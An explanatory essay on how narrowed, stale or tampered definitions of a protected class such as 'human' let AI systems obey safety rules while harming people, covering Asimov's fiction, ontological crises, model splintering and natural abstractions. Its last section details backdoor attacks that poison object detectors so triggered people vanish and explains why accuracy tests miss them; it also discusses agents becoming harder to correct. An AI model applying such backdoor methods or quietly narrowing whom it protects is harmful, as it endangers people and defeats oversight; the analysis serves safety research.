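# How altered definitions of protected classes defeat an AI system's safety rules

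## Protective rules and the definitions they depend on

Many safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) systems protect a class of things. A factory robot must not strike a human, a targeting system must not select a civilian, and a software agent must not touch computers outside its permission. The things a rule protects are its protected class (the phrase has a separate meaning in anti-discrimination law). A rule is class-based if it applies only to things the system has placed in a given class. Every class-based rule needs a definition, which is whatever determines in practice whether the system puts a thing in the class. If the definition is wrong, outdated or has been tampered with, the system can obey the rule and still injure people its designers meant to protect.

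Isaac Asimov used such a case in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). His robots follow three laws, which he first stated together in the story "Runaround" in March 1942, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

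In the novel, the people of the planet Solaria have vanished and left their robots behind. D.G. Baley, the captain of a visiting ship, tries to question the overseer of an estate, a robot in the form of a woman, and it attacks him at once. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, a plot summary on a fan wiki, another character later works out that the overseer counts only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human. Baley lacks the accent, but the overseer accepts his companion Gladia as human because she is a native of the planet and has it. Even so, her status does not cancel the robot's orders to destroy intruders. According to TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire*, a page on another fan wiki, removing a law from a robot's brain would have required redesigning the technology from the ground up, which would take decades or centuries, so the Solarians kept the law and changed the definition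 of "human" instead.

Accent was a poor test of whom the robots should protect, even for the Solarians. According to Fandom's summary, Baley objects that a Solarian could be attacked by his own robots after one slip of the tongue. A good mimic from another planet would presumably have been safe.

Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) reads the stories as thought experiments in engineering and treats the word "human" as one of the laws' weak points. A designer could define a human being for a robot by skin colour, a range of heights or a way of speaking, and so change the robot's behaviour without changing the laws. Asimov had already used height this way in *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958), where a man from a uniformly tall society persuades a robot that a much shorter visitor is not human. The robots in the 1985 novel reason that if different robots have different narrow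 definitions, "there can only be measureless destruction", so they define human beings as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*.

A genetic definition of a human is hard to fault as text, but a robot cannot inspect a stranger's genes from across a room. It will use a stand-in such as shape, voice or behaviour, and that stand-in will determine whom it treats as human. Behaviour would be a poor choice. In "Evidence" (1946), another story that Clarke discusses, a politician cannot prove from conduct alone that his rival is a robot.

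### The form of the rule

A class-based rule has the form "for every x, if x is in the protected class, do not harm x". The system breaks the rule, as the system itself applies it, only when it harms something it places in that class. If it places nothing in the class, it cannot break the rule, whatever it harms. A robot with an empty protected class could kill everyone in a city and still obey its rule. Logicians would call the statement "the robot harmed no member of its protected class" vacuously true, just as "every phone in this room is off" is true in a room without phones.

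Asimov described a similar case in *The Naked Sun* (1957). His detective imagines an uncrewed warship whose robotic brain assumes every other ship is uncrewed too. It could destroy crewed ships without recognizing that humans were aboard.

Let P be the set of people the rule is meant to protect, such as all human beings. The rule is meant to prevent harm to the people in both P and H, but the system can count only those in both D and H. If someone takes people out of D while the system's conduct stays the same, the number of breaches it counts can fall but can never rise. So a definition that leaves people out never produces a worse compliance record than a complete one, and may well produce a better one.

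An altered definition can also weaken more than one rule. Asimov's First Law protects humans, and his Second Law requires robots to obey them. A person excluded from the definition of "human" therefore loses both the First Law's protection and the power to order a robot to stop harming him.

A changed definition is harder to spot than a changed rule. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction, so that the robots will not keep "rescuing" staff from harmless doses of radiation. Anyone who compared that law with the standard one would notice the missing words. The same comparison would reveal no change on Solaria, where the law keeps its standard wording but the robots' definition of a human being depends on accent. Clarke derived from the stories an additional "Meta-Law", under which a robot may not act unless its actions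 are subject to the Laws of Robotics. The Solarian overseer would probably satisfy this too, because it applies the laws but does not count a person with the wrong accent as human. Clarke also called for audits that can detect intentional and unintentional changes in how a robot implements the laws, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

Some rules for software agents instead list what the agent may act on and protect everything else. If that list includes too much, it leaves out of protection things that should be protected, just as a definition of "human" that is too narrow does.

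### Where a definition sits

In an AI system, the definition can be in any of five places, and one rule often draws on several of them. An invented example accompanies each place.

- Written text. A warehouse manual orders the robots to stop for staff, and defines staff as people on the payroll. Lorry drivers and agency workers walk the same floor and are on somebody else's payroll.
- Training labels, the tags that people attach to the examples from which a model learns. The annotators for an orchard robot mark every standing figure as a person and leave the kneeling fruit pickers unmarked, because their guidelines mention only upright figures.
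- A learned representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes a thing or concept. A care robot can tell patients from furniture. After further training on pictures of bedrooms, its pattern for a patient under a blanket has moved close to its pattern for bedding.
- A database. A delivery company bars its drones from flying low over schools and keeps a table of buildings. A school moved into an old carpet shop last spring, and the table still lists a shop.
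- Instructions at run time. An employee tells an email assistant to treat every address on a list as a test account. Forty of the addresses belong to customers.

Similarly, the lower robots on Solaria depended on their overseer to tell them whether a given creature was human.

A sound definition in one place does not fix a bad one elsewhere. The orchard's written policy may cover "every human being" while the robot's camera software has never learned to recognize a person who is kneeling. The places also differ in how easy they are to inspect. An auditor can compare this year's manual or database with last year's, line by line. A trained model has no line that defines "person", so the auditor has to test it on many examples. Clarke expected this difficulty in 1993. He thought most of a machine's values would be implicit, with effects scattered across the system and no single module that someone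 could remove and replace.

### How a definition goes wrong

Narrowing makes a definition leave out entities it should cover, as on Solaria, while widening makes it include entities it should not. Widening the definition in a protective rule also causes problems. A robot that counts machines as human may refuse to let anyone switch them off, or may divide its help between the people and the machines in a burning building. Clarke notes a scene in *Robots and Empire* where a humanlike robot confuses an ordinary one enough to slow its reactions.

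Widening the definition of a protected class can also lead to a narrower one. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a manufacturer asks its robots to learn which humans they ought to obey. Two of them decide to go by fitness of mind and character rather than bodily form, and by that test they judge each other to be human, and fitter than the rest. Clarke concludes that, by this reasoning, the robots would apply the word "human" first to themselves as well as to people, and eventually only to themselves.

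Rebinding means attaching an old rule to new categories after a change in a system's ontology, which is the set of categories it uses to describe the world and the relations among them. Suppose a street robot has a rule about pedestrians, and its new software sorts moving things into "walking" and "wheeled". Somebody, or the robot itself, must decide which category the rule now covers. If the choice is "walking", a man in a wheelchair loses his protection, although no one meant to exclude him. In the severe version of this problem, which theorists call an ontological crisis, an agent's goals refer to things that its new picture of the world does not contain.

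A stale label is a class entry that was once right but became wrong because the world changed and nobody updated it, like the carpet shop in the drone company's table. Clarke gives a medical example in which a family of viruses mutates so fast that a diagnostic system's reference data becomes outdated.

The causes also need separating, because each calls for a different remedy. Designers can get the definition wrong from the start. The software in the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Better design and broader testing are the obvious response to such errors, and to most outdated labels, which appear because no one planned for updates. Tampering is deliberate, and the usual defence is to control who can change the definition, although this would not have helped on Solaria, where the tamperers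 owned the robots. Finally, the system's own learning can shift a definition even when the original was correct and no one tampered with it. The two robots in the 1974 story arrive at their definition by working conscientiously on a task that humans set them. A definition that can change in this way needs checking again after every round of learning, even if it passed the first inspection.

### A site with 1,000 people

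Suppose a machine on a building site has a rule against striking people, but its definition of a person covers only 950 of the 1,000 workers. The other 50 wear a new reflective suit, so the software classifies them as equipment and the rule doesn't protect them. If the machine struck all 50, its log would still list 950 people and full compliance, with perhaps 50 entries for contact with equipment.

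A machine on a neighbouring site recognises all 1,000 people there and strikes 50 of them. Its log shows 50 breaches, a compliance rate of 95 per cent. Both machines may have hurt the same number of workers, but a manager who had only the logs would prefer the one with the narrowed definition. The engineers would try to fix the other, starting from its 50 recorded incidents.

Open breaches are not necessarily a milder fault than a narrowed definition. If the breaches occur at random, each worker on the second site has a 5 per cent chance of injury per day, and about a 40 per cent chance of at least one injury over ten days (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The narrowed definition puts the same 50 people at risk every day and no one else. It is more dangerous, however, in that nobody reading the log has a reason to fix it.

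A count made independently of the machine could expose an altered definition. If a badge reader at the gate registers 1,000 people and the machine's log has 950, then 50 people are missing from the log. But the totals would match if the machine's definition also included 50 shop-window dummies, so someone would have to compare the two lists name by name.

### Recognition errors and deliberate breaches

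A camera facing a low sun may miss a worker it would have detected a minute later. This is a one-off recognition error, because the definition still covers him. Repeating the test in good conditions, with the same worker and others like him, can distinguish such an error from a faulty definition. If the machine misses everyone in a reflective suit, in good light, day after day, its definition is faulty. Some cases fall in between, such as a detector that misses people in those suits three times in ten.

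A system that knowingly breaks a protective rule recognizes that the rule covers its victim and harms him anyway. Giskard, a robot in *Robots and Empire*, alters a man's brain because he judges that humanity as a whole needs it, and he has no doubt that the man is human. Stricter training or a higher priority for the rule might restrain such a system, but neither would help against a narrowed definition of the protected class, because the system is already obeying the rule under that definition.

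A system can also misjudge the act rather than the victim. Clarke cites a story in which a human murders someone with poison by telling one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and another to serve it. A character in *The Naked Sun* complains that the First Law really forbids only what a robot does "to its knowledge". That qualification allows harm when a robot doesn't know what its act will do or who counts as human, but only the latter is a failure in how the protected class is defined.

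Clarke concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction cannot establish that, because a novelist decides what his robots do. A story can show that a failure is possible and which assumptions produce it, and a formal argument can show this more rigorously. Logic alone is enough to demonstrate the empty-class case. Finding out how readily definitions shift in working systems requires experiments, in which researchers change one thing, such as the training labels, and measure whom the system then misses. Because researchers choose both the system and the change, the rates they find may not match those in ordinary use. Accident investigations and incident reports can establish that a failure happened outside the laboratory and what harm it caused, but they seldom isolate a single cause, and they rely on logs that may never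 have recorded the missing people as people.

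## What theory says happens when an agent replaces its categories

When a learning system replaces its categories, its goals and protective rules have to be redefined in terms of the new ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the standard treatment of the severe case, called an ontological crisis.

His first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If it later adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no clearly defined atoms. In that case, the goal assigns no value, high or low, to any state in the new model, and the agent cannot plan until something settles what the goal means.

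De Blanc rejects one way to avoid the crisis, which is to write the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings. These stay the same whatever model the agent adopts, but the people who build agents care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal refers only to a signal may manipulate the signal. A robot whose rule forbade it to see an injured person, for example, could comply by turning its camera away.

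### Four cells become five

De Blanc's method works on small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent replaces its old model, O₀, with a new one, O₁. Its goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that matches each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a set of probabilities over several states of O₀. The agent can then value states of O₁ with the translated goal U∘φ, which means applying φ and then U.

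He sets three criteria for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match their states one to one. If they have nearly identical structure, φ should come close to a one-to-one match.

To make "close" measurable, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new (it need not be a true inverse), and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and A the table of probabilities for each sensor reading in each state. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly Q approximates P and equals zero when they match, summed over the columns of the tables. The best pair of maps minimises

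Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first term compares two ways of predicting what an action does. The agent can use the new model directly, or it can translate its state into the old model, predict there and translate back. The second term compares predicted sensor readings, and the last two do the same in the other direction. (The formula as printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which the sizes of the tables rule out. The version here follows de Blanc's prose.)

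He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several solutions that no small change could improve. His best φ was:

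| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave the four cells utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Translating it through φ gives the five cells utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect.

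The following extends De Blanc's example to protective rules, which he does not discuss. Suppose a rule protects old cell 2 with weight 1 and the other cells with weight 0, perhaps because someone sleeps there. Passing those weights through the table gives the new cells weights of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. New cell 3 is now about half protected, although the old rule protected each cell either fully or not at all.

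The effect of half protection depends on how the agent uses the number. An agent that would wreck a fully protected cell only for a gain above 100 units would wreck new cell 3 for a gain above 50.3. An agent that rounds to all or nothing, with a cut-off of 0.5, would protect the cell fully, but only by luck. Because the corridor is symmetric, the mirror image of de Blanc's map scores exactly as well on his formula, but it gives new cell 3 a value of 0.496, which rounds to no protection. The random starting point of the search could determine which map the agent ends up with.

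The map compares the behaviour of two models, so neither number depends on whether someone is asleep in new cell 3. It would produce 0.503 whether the cell was occupied or empty. More generally, φ cannot distinguish two kinds of thing that respond to the agent's actions in the same way and look the same to its sensors, even if one is a sleeping child and the other is a sack of flour.

The split does no damage when the protected class covers both sides of it. If the rule had protected old cells 2 and 3, the new weights would have been 0, 1, 0.999, 1 and 0. The damage occurs when the boundary of the class runs through a new category. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is roughly true for most cells, but new cell 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its two neighbours is a more likely result.

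De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. It also requires both models to be fully specified, which is rarely possible when a system has learned its own model.

### Diamonds and fundamental carbon

It is harder to write a goal that will survive a change of model when the designers don't know what the later model will look like. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, illustrates this with an imaginary program that has unlimited computing power and whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

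Two obstacles remain. The designers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, which Arbital calls the unknown substrate. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but not know how to find diamonds in the agent's internal model, which Arbital calls the unknown representation. Someone who has a perfect definition of "human being" but doesn't know how to find that concept in a trained neural network has the second problem.

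Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon is a basic type of object with the code 6. The agent counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of the universes it considers actually works that way, so the simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera.

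So the agent tries to make diamonds in the universe that it thinks contains the computer. Arbital leaves open what that would look like from outside. It describes the agent as caring only about diamonds made of "fundamental" carbon, because giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks produces the same behaviour as believing in those universes and being indifferent to everything in them.

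The common-sense response is for the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of specifying how to do this the utility rebinding problem, and says nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably a candidate for very small models, but not for anything like this case.

A protective rule fails differently from a goal. The diamond maximiser still has something to pursue, even if it believes that thing is very unlikely. A rule that protects only "fundamental" persons would protect nobody in a world of atoms, so it would forbid nothing. Arbital compares this to people who feel that life has lost its meaning once they learn that everyone they love is a collection of atoms. Most people who study chemistry get over this or never feel it, so human minds evidently manage some form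 of rebinding. De Blanc suggested finding out how they do it.

An agent is more likely to replace its categories because it finds a more efficient representation than because it discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels at once, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they consist of. Similarly, a delivery robot might stop representing "a person" and start representing "a moving obstacle, 70 kilograms, unpredictable" because it can plan routes faster that way.

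In his philosophy master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) noted that the problem had not yet arisen in practice because programmers still controlled changes to a system's representations by hand. He expected it to matter more as systems learned more and worked with less supervision. He also reproduced a 2011 table in which Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, rated the dangers of different crises. Armstrong saw no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the agent. He rated the danger very high if the crisis scrambles the agent's goal but leaves the agent able to act, although people may be able to detect the change. He gave the highest rating to a goal that survives with a lot of noise added, because that change would be hard to detect. These are one person's judgements, but they fit the building-site machine, whose log showed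 full compliance while its definition left out 50 workers.

### Redefining a person by parts

Nearly everyone would agree on the right answer in the diamond case, but the right answer for "person" depends partly on values.

Suppose an agent stops treating people as single, basic objects and starts describing minds by their components, such as brain regions and cognitive abilities. Its rule about persons now needs a list of components. Arbital uses chimpanzees as an example. Their brain architecture is similar to ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have no recursive language (the ability to nest one phrase inside another without limit). Any list will either include or exclude them, so whoever or whatever produces the list settles a moral question that the old category had left open, possibly without noticing. More facts about chimpanzees would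 not settle the question, since the example assumes that all the facts are known.

The diamond maximiser faces a small version of the same question once it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts.

Such a list can exclude human beings too. A definition that excluded chimpanzees because they lack recursive language would also exclude newborn babies and some people who have had strokes, which its author might well not have intended.

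Pärnpuu argues in his thesis that the ontology identification problem is really several problems, which helps to explain why some translations are much harder than others. In the easiest, a "bridge law" links each old category to a new one, as physics links heat to the motion of molecules, so the agent can swap one description for the other. In cases of multiple realizability, one higher-level category corresponds to many different lower-level ones. Pain is the usual example. A human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain while their brains are in different physical states, and one human brain can realise the same pain in different ways at different times. A rule that protects anything capable of pain would therefore need a long list of physical states, and each omission would narrow the protected class.

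An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret a category cannot always resolve the question by asking its programmers, because "programmer" is also a category it may need to reinterpret. In Arbital's example, the agent's instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, but the agent reports that it can find only quantum fields. It has to identify its programmers before it can ask them anything. Anyone the definition no longer covers also loses the authority to correct it, as with Asimov's first two laws.

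The designers could stop the regress by fixing a channel in advance, such as one terminal or one cryptographic key, and having the agent obey whatever comes through it. The agent would then need no concept of a programmer, but it would obey a thief who had the key. Or the designers could define programmers as the agents who caused the code to exist, which does not depend on what anyone is made of. That definition might include former employees and the software tools that wrote part of the code.

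### Model splintering

Armstrong later described a broader version of the problem, called model splintering. In his account, a model has a set of features (such as colour or pressure), a set of environments in which it should work, and a rule that predicts some features from others. A refinement is a newer model that covers all the old environments and predicts at least as well. Because the newer model usually makes finer distinctions, one old environment may correspond to many new ones. Let q map each new environment e that has an old counterpart to that counterpart, dropping the extra detail. If R is a reward on the old model, then a reward R\* on the new model carries it over correctly when R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every such e.

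Many versions of R\* can satisfy that equation. Armstrong's example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a machine that learns to sort objects in a place where everything red is a cube and everything blue is egg-shaped. It is rewarded for finding red cubes, called "rubes". Once it represents colour and shape separately, "count the red things" and "count the cubes" both reproduce the old reward exactly, but they give different rewards for a red egg. Armstrong calls this reward splintered because it has no single natural extension to the new cases.

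Refining a theory does not always require changing the safety rules that depend on it. For example, a physicist who moves from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation, which accounts for differences between gases, can keep a safety rule about temperature unchanged.

A hospital robot might learn its rule about patients on a ward where every ill person wears a wristband. With a finer model, "patient" could come to mean "wears a wristband" or "is ill", and the difference matters when a visitor without a wristband collapses in the corridor. A test on the old cases could not reveal which meaning the robot had adopted, because by definition every correct R\* agrees with R wherever the old model applied. Testers would have to think of a new kind of case to tell the two meanings apart.

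Splintering, in which a system's own categories change, is easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of inputs unlike the training data. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs, and has learned to go by colour, will label a white cat "dog". Its categories are the same as before, but the input is unfamiliar. Splintering can instead make the system treat the same photograph of a cat differently after an update. Engineers can watch for unfamiliar inputs, but to prevent splintering they need to check the updates.

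Strange inputs and changes to a system's model often go together, because a strange input may prompt the system to refine its model, and Armstrong treats the two as closely connected. In most neural networks, the formal structure stays fixed and training changes only the numbers inside it, so whether training has changed the network's "features" depends on what the observer counts as a feature. Armstrong's proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is meant to extend a concept sensibly beyond the point where it splits.

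### Losing a category altogether

Rebinding requires the new model to contain something suitable to attach the rule to, and it may not. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider agents that can alter their own representations, their own learning procedure and their own rules for accepting further changes. Such an agent might improve its score on a narrow task by discarding internal distinctions that seem unnecessary for earning reward. It may need some of those distinctions to represent consent, deception or harm. Without them, the agent treats corrections that depend on them as noise or isolated exceptions. For example, if a supervisor labels six photographs of a worker whom a robot keeps failing to detect, the robot might memorise the photographs and still fail to detect her the next morning.

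Running the corridor example backwards gives a rough illustration, though this again goes beyond de Blanc's paper. Suppose the agent starts with five cells, protects only the third, and then adopts the four-cell model because it is simpler. De Blanc's formula treats the two models symmetrically, so his published φ⁻¹ now translates between them. It gives the four cells weights of 0, 0.270, 0.283 and 0, so no cell keeps a third of the original protection. The supervisor can't restore that protection by pointing at the original cell, because the agent's model no longer contains it.

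Wang and colleagues call an agent teachable if it can still absorb new human information after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself. They argue that tests of current behaviour cannot show that an agent is teachable, because it may keep passing them while becoming harder to correct.

The experiments were small and compared a classifier whose training on artificial data was capped at a fixed number of updates with one trained for 2.4 times as many. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 per cent with the cap and 91.5 per cent without it, but the gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058 without the cap. Both versions then received the same limited correction. On held-out correction data, the capped version improved by 0.0050 and the uncapped one by 0.0044. Per unit of parameter change, the improvement was 23 per cent smaller without the cap.

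Those differences are well within the reported spreads. The two improvements, for instance, have ranges of ±0.0039 and ±0.0033, so chance could account for the gap. Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy illustration and rely on the consistent direction of the results. A more basic limitation for protected classes is that the classifier never modified itself or gave up the capacity to represent anything. Wang and colleagues kept the model family fixed and chose how long to train. The experiments offer weak evidence that too much optimisation makes a system harder to correct, and they do not test whether a system can lose a concept its rules depend on.

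### Whether learners converge on "human"

This worry would be much smaller if any capable learner ended up with roughly our category of human beings, because a new model would then have an obvious category to apply the old rule to. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the more general claim that the world contains compact summaries, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of minds should converge. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that opposes the hypothesis, attributes it to John Wentworth, described in AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) as an independent alignment researcher who works on formalizing abstraction. Another critical essay, *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, concedes that alignment would become much more tractable if the hypothesis were true.

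*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It examines when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. This would mean that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers.

Wentworth and Lorell's answer has two conditions, and they call a hidden variable that meets both a natural latent. The first, mediation, is that the observations are independent of one another once the variable is known, so the variable accounts for all the information they share. The second, redundancy, is that each observation on its own is enough to determine the variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature,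 and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of another.

These conditions are sufficient. Mediation means that Bob's variable accounts for everything the two observations share. Redundancy means that Alice's variable can be determined from either observation alone, so it is part of what they share. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use one of the observations as his hidden variable, and Alice's guarantee would then fail unless that observation determined Alice's variable.

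"Human" looks like a fair candidate. A face, a voice or a hand is usually enough to identify a human, which is approximately what redundancy requires. Wentworth and Lorell give three pieces of evidence that convergence happens in practice. The first is that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. The second is that separately trained neural networks have been merged successfully. The third is 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

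But natural latents do not always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell do not test whether "human" is one. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the relevant observations, which may not hold when an agent changes its model because the old one predicted badly. Even where a translation exists, the agent still has to use it when applying its rule.

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends the weaker claim that learners may share concepts because they faced similar pressures, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. On this view, agreement between systems trained on similar human data does not prove that their shared concepts are features of the world. That agreement may not hold when the architecture or the training changes.

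The essay's main case is a study of image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. Standard classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples correctly. After a barely visible change to the pixels, chosen to mislead the classifier, it confidently labels the image a toaster, though people still see an apple. Fort and colleagues then trained classifiers on the same images at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. The resulting categories were much closer to human ones. To get these classifiers to label a picture of a cloud as a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, which makes the picture look more like a mountain to people too. The standard classifiers' agreement with people on ordinary photographs was therefore real but shallow, and it took a particular design to deepen it. The study also supports the optimists, because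 it shows that deeper agreement is achievable.

Borderline cases are a problem for the natural abstraction argument even if convergence is strong. Wentworth and Lorell's results allow for approximation error, measured as an average. Suppose an observation settles whether something is human in 999 cases out of 1,000 and leaves even odds in the last. The average uncertainty is then 0.001 bits, which would pass almost any test of approximate redundancy. In a city of a million people, the same proportion would leave 1,000 people with even odds of being classed as human. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because the people a learner finds ambiguous are those who differ most from its typical examples.

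A category can also be useful for prediction but bad for protecting people. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) points out that the quality of an abstraction depends on the questions it is used to answer. A physicist can treat a plane as frictionless and ignore its atoms when predicting where a rolling mass will end up. A robot that needs to predict what will move across a warehouse floor might reasonably group an unconscious man with the pallets, but a rule against running people over would not protect him if it relied on that grouping.

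Convergence would not settle the chimpanzee case either. Two learners could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain, and even on a category of great apes that includes both chimpanzees and humans, but someone would still have to decide whether a rule that protects persons covers the chimpanzee.

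## Experiments that change what a vision system counts as a person

Most experiments that change what a vision system counts as a person use an object detector. This program takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a robot has a rule about people, this list often determines whom the rule covers.

A detector learns its classes from thousands of images in which annotators have drawn boxes around the objects and given each box a class. Training adjusts the detector until its boxes overlap with the annotators' boxes and have the same classes. If the annotators leave someone without a box, training treats that person as background and penalises the detector for finding them.

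A confidence threshold turns the score into a decision. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used a threshold of 0.5, so a figure with a score of 0.51 counted as a person and one with a score of 0.49 was ignored. A lower threshold catches more people but produces more false alarms. The threshold is therefore part of the definition of a person, and someone who changes it can narrow or widen the protected class without retraining the model.

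### Making people vanish

*BadDet* is an early study of backdoors in object detectors. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Chan and colleagues implanted theirs through data poisoning, putting chosen examples into the training data to change what a model learns. Their trigger was a small chessboard pattern. They tested the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on the public image collections PASCAL VOC and COCO.

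In the experiment closest to the Solarian case, researchers altered 20 per cent of the training images so that people with a particular pattern on them had no bounding boxes. The pattern then caused detectors trained on these images to miss between 55 and 80 per cent of people. It caused detectors trained on unaltered images to miss fewer than 5 per cent, so the pattern was not simply hiding people from view.

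Even with a lower threshold, the system would have detected few of the people it missed. People without the pattern had average scores above 0.75, while those it missed averaged below 0.22, and more than 80 per cent of them scored under 0.15.

Other versions of the experiment widened the class, making the detector report people who were not there. With 10 per cent of the images poisoned, the pattern had this effect in at least 95 per cent of cases. Chan and colleagues point out that such a false detection on a motorway could make a self-driving car brake and cause a crash. False detections were easier to cause than missed ones. This is probably because the detector only has to memorise the pattern to report a nonexistent person, whereas missing a real one requires it to learn that the pattern cancels out a person's features.

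### Why accuracy tests miss the change

An ordinary accuracy test uses images without the trigger, and Chan and colleagues report that the poisoned detectors performed within 10 per cent of clean ones on such images. The table gives their results for the attack that makes people vanish from the detector's output. The scores are average precision, a figure out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and falls when it draws false boxes.

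| Detector and images | People who vanished with the trigger | "Person" score without trigger | "Person" score with trigger | All-class score without trigger | All-class score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.3% | 76.6 | 27.1 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 80.0% | 56.8 | 11.2 | 36.9 | 36.1 |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 55.3% | 76.8 | 51.0 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 57.4% | 75.3 | 32.1 | 53.9 | 53.5 |

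Even a tester who put the trigger on every person could miss the fault by reading only the average score across all classes. VOC has 20 classes, so a 49.5-point fall in one of them lowers the average by about 2.5 points. COCO has 80 classes, so a 45.6-point fall in the "person" score lowers the average by about 0.6 points. The separate "person" score would expose the fault, but only on images that contain the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to include it.

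### How well the triggers work outside their training conditions

Some early success rates were too high. A detector can put two boxes on one object, and Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that it often does. They repeated the relabelling version of the 2022 attack on COCO with three detectors. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen class about 99 per cent of the time, but the detectors also still reported the true class for 45 to 76 per cent of the objects. A robot that stops whenever any box has the class "person" would still stop for a man whom its detector labels as both a person and a car. (These tests covered many kinds of object, not only people.)

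Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to implant a backdoor in a detector. Their attack also changes the training objective, so the attacker must control the training itself, as an outside contractor might. With half the images poisoned, the attack made detectors miss 97 to 98 per cent of triggered objects in COCO. The detectors lost between 1 and 6 points of average precision on clean images.

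The same attack worked less often with physical triggers. It hid 93 to 98 per cent of traffic signs from the detector in digitally altered images with the trigger in a fixed position, but only 60 to 85 per cent in photographs of real signs with real triggers. Signs are rigid and usually face the road, so a trigger on a moving person's jacket could well work even less often.

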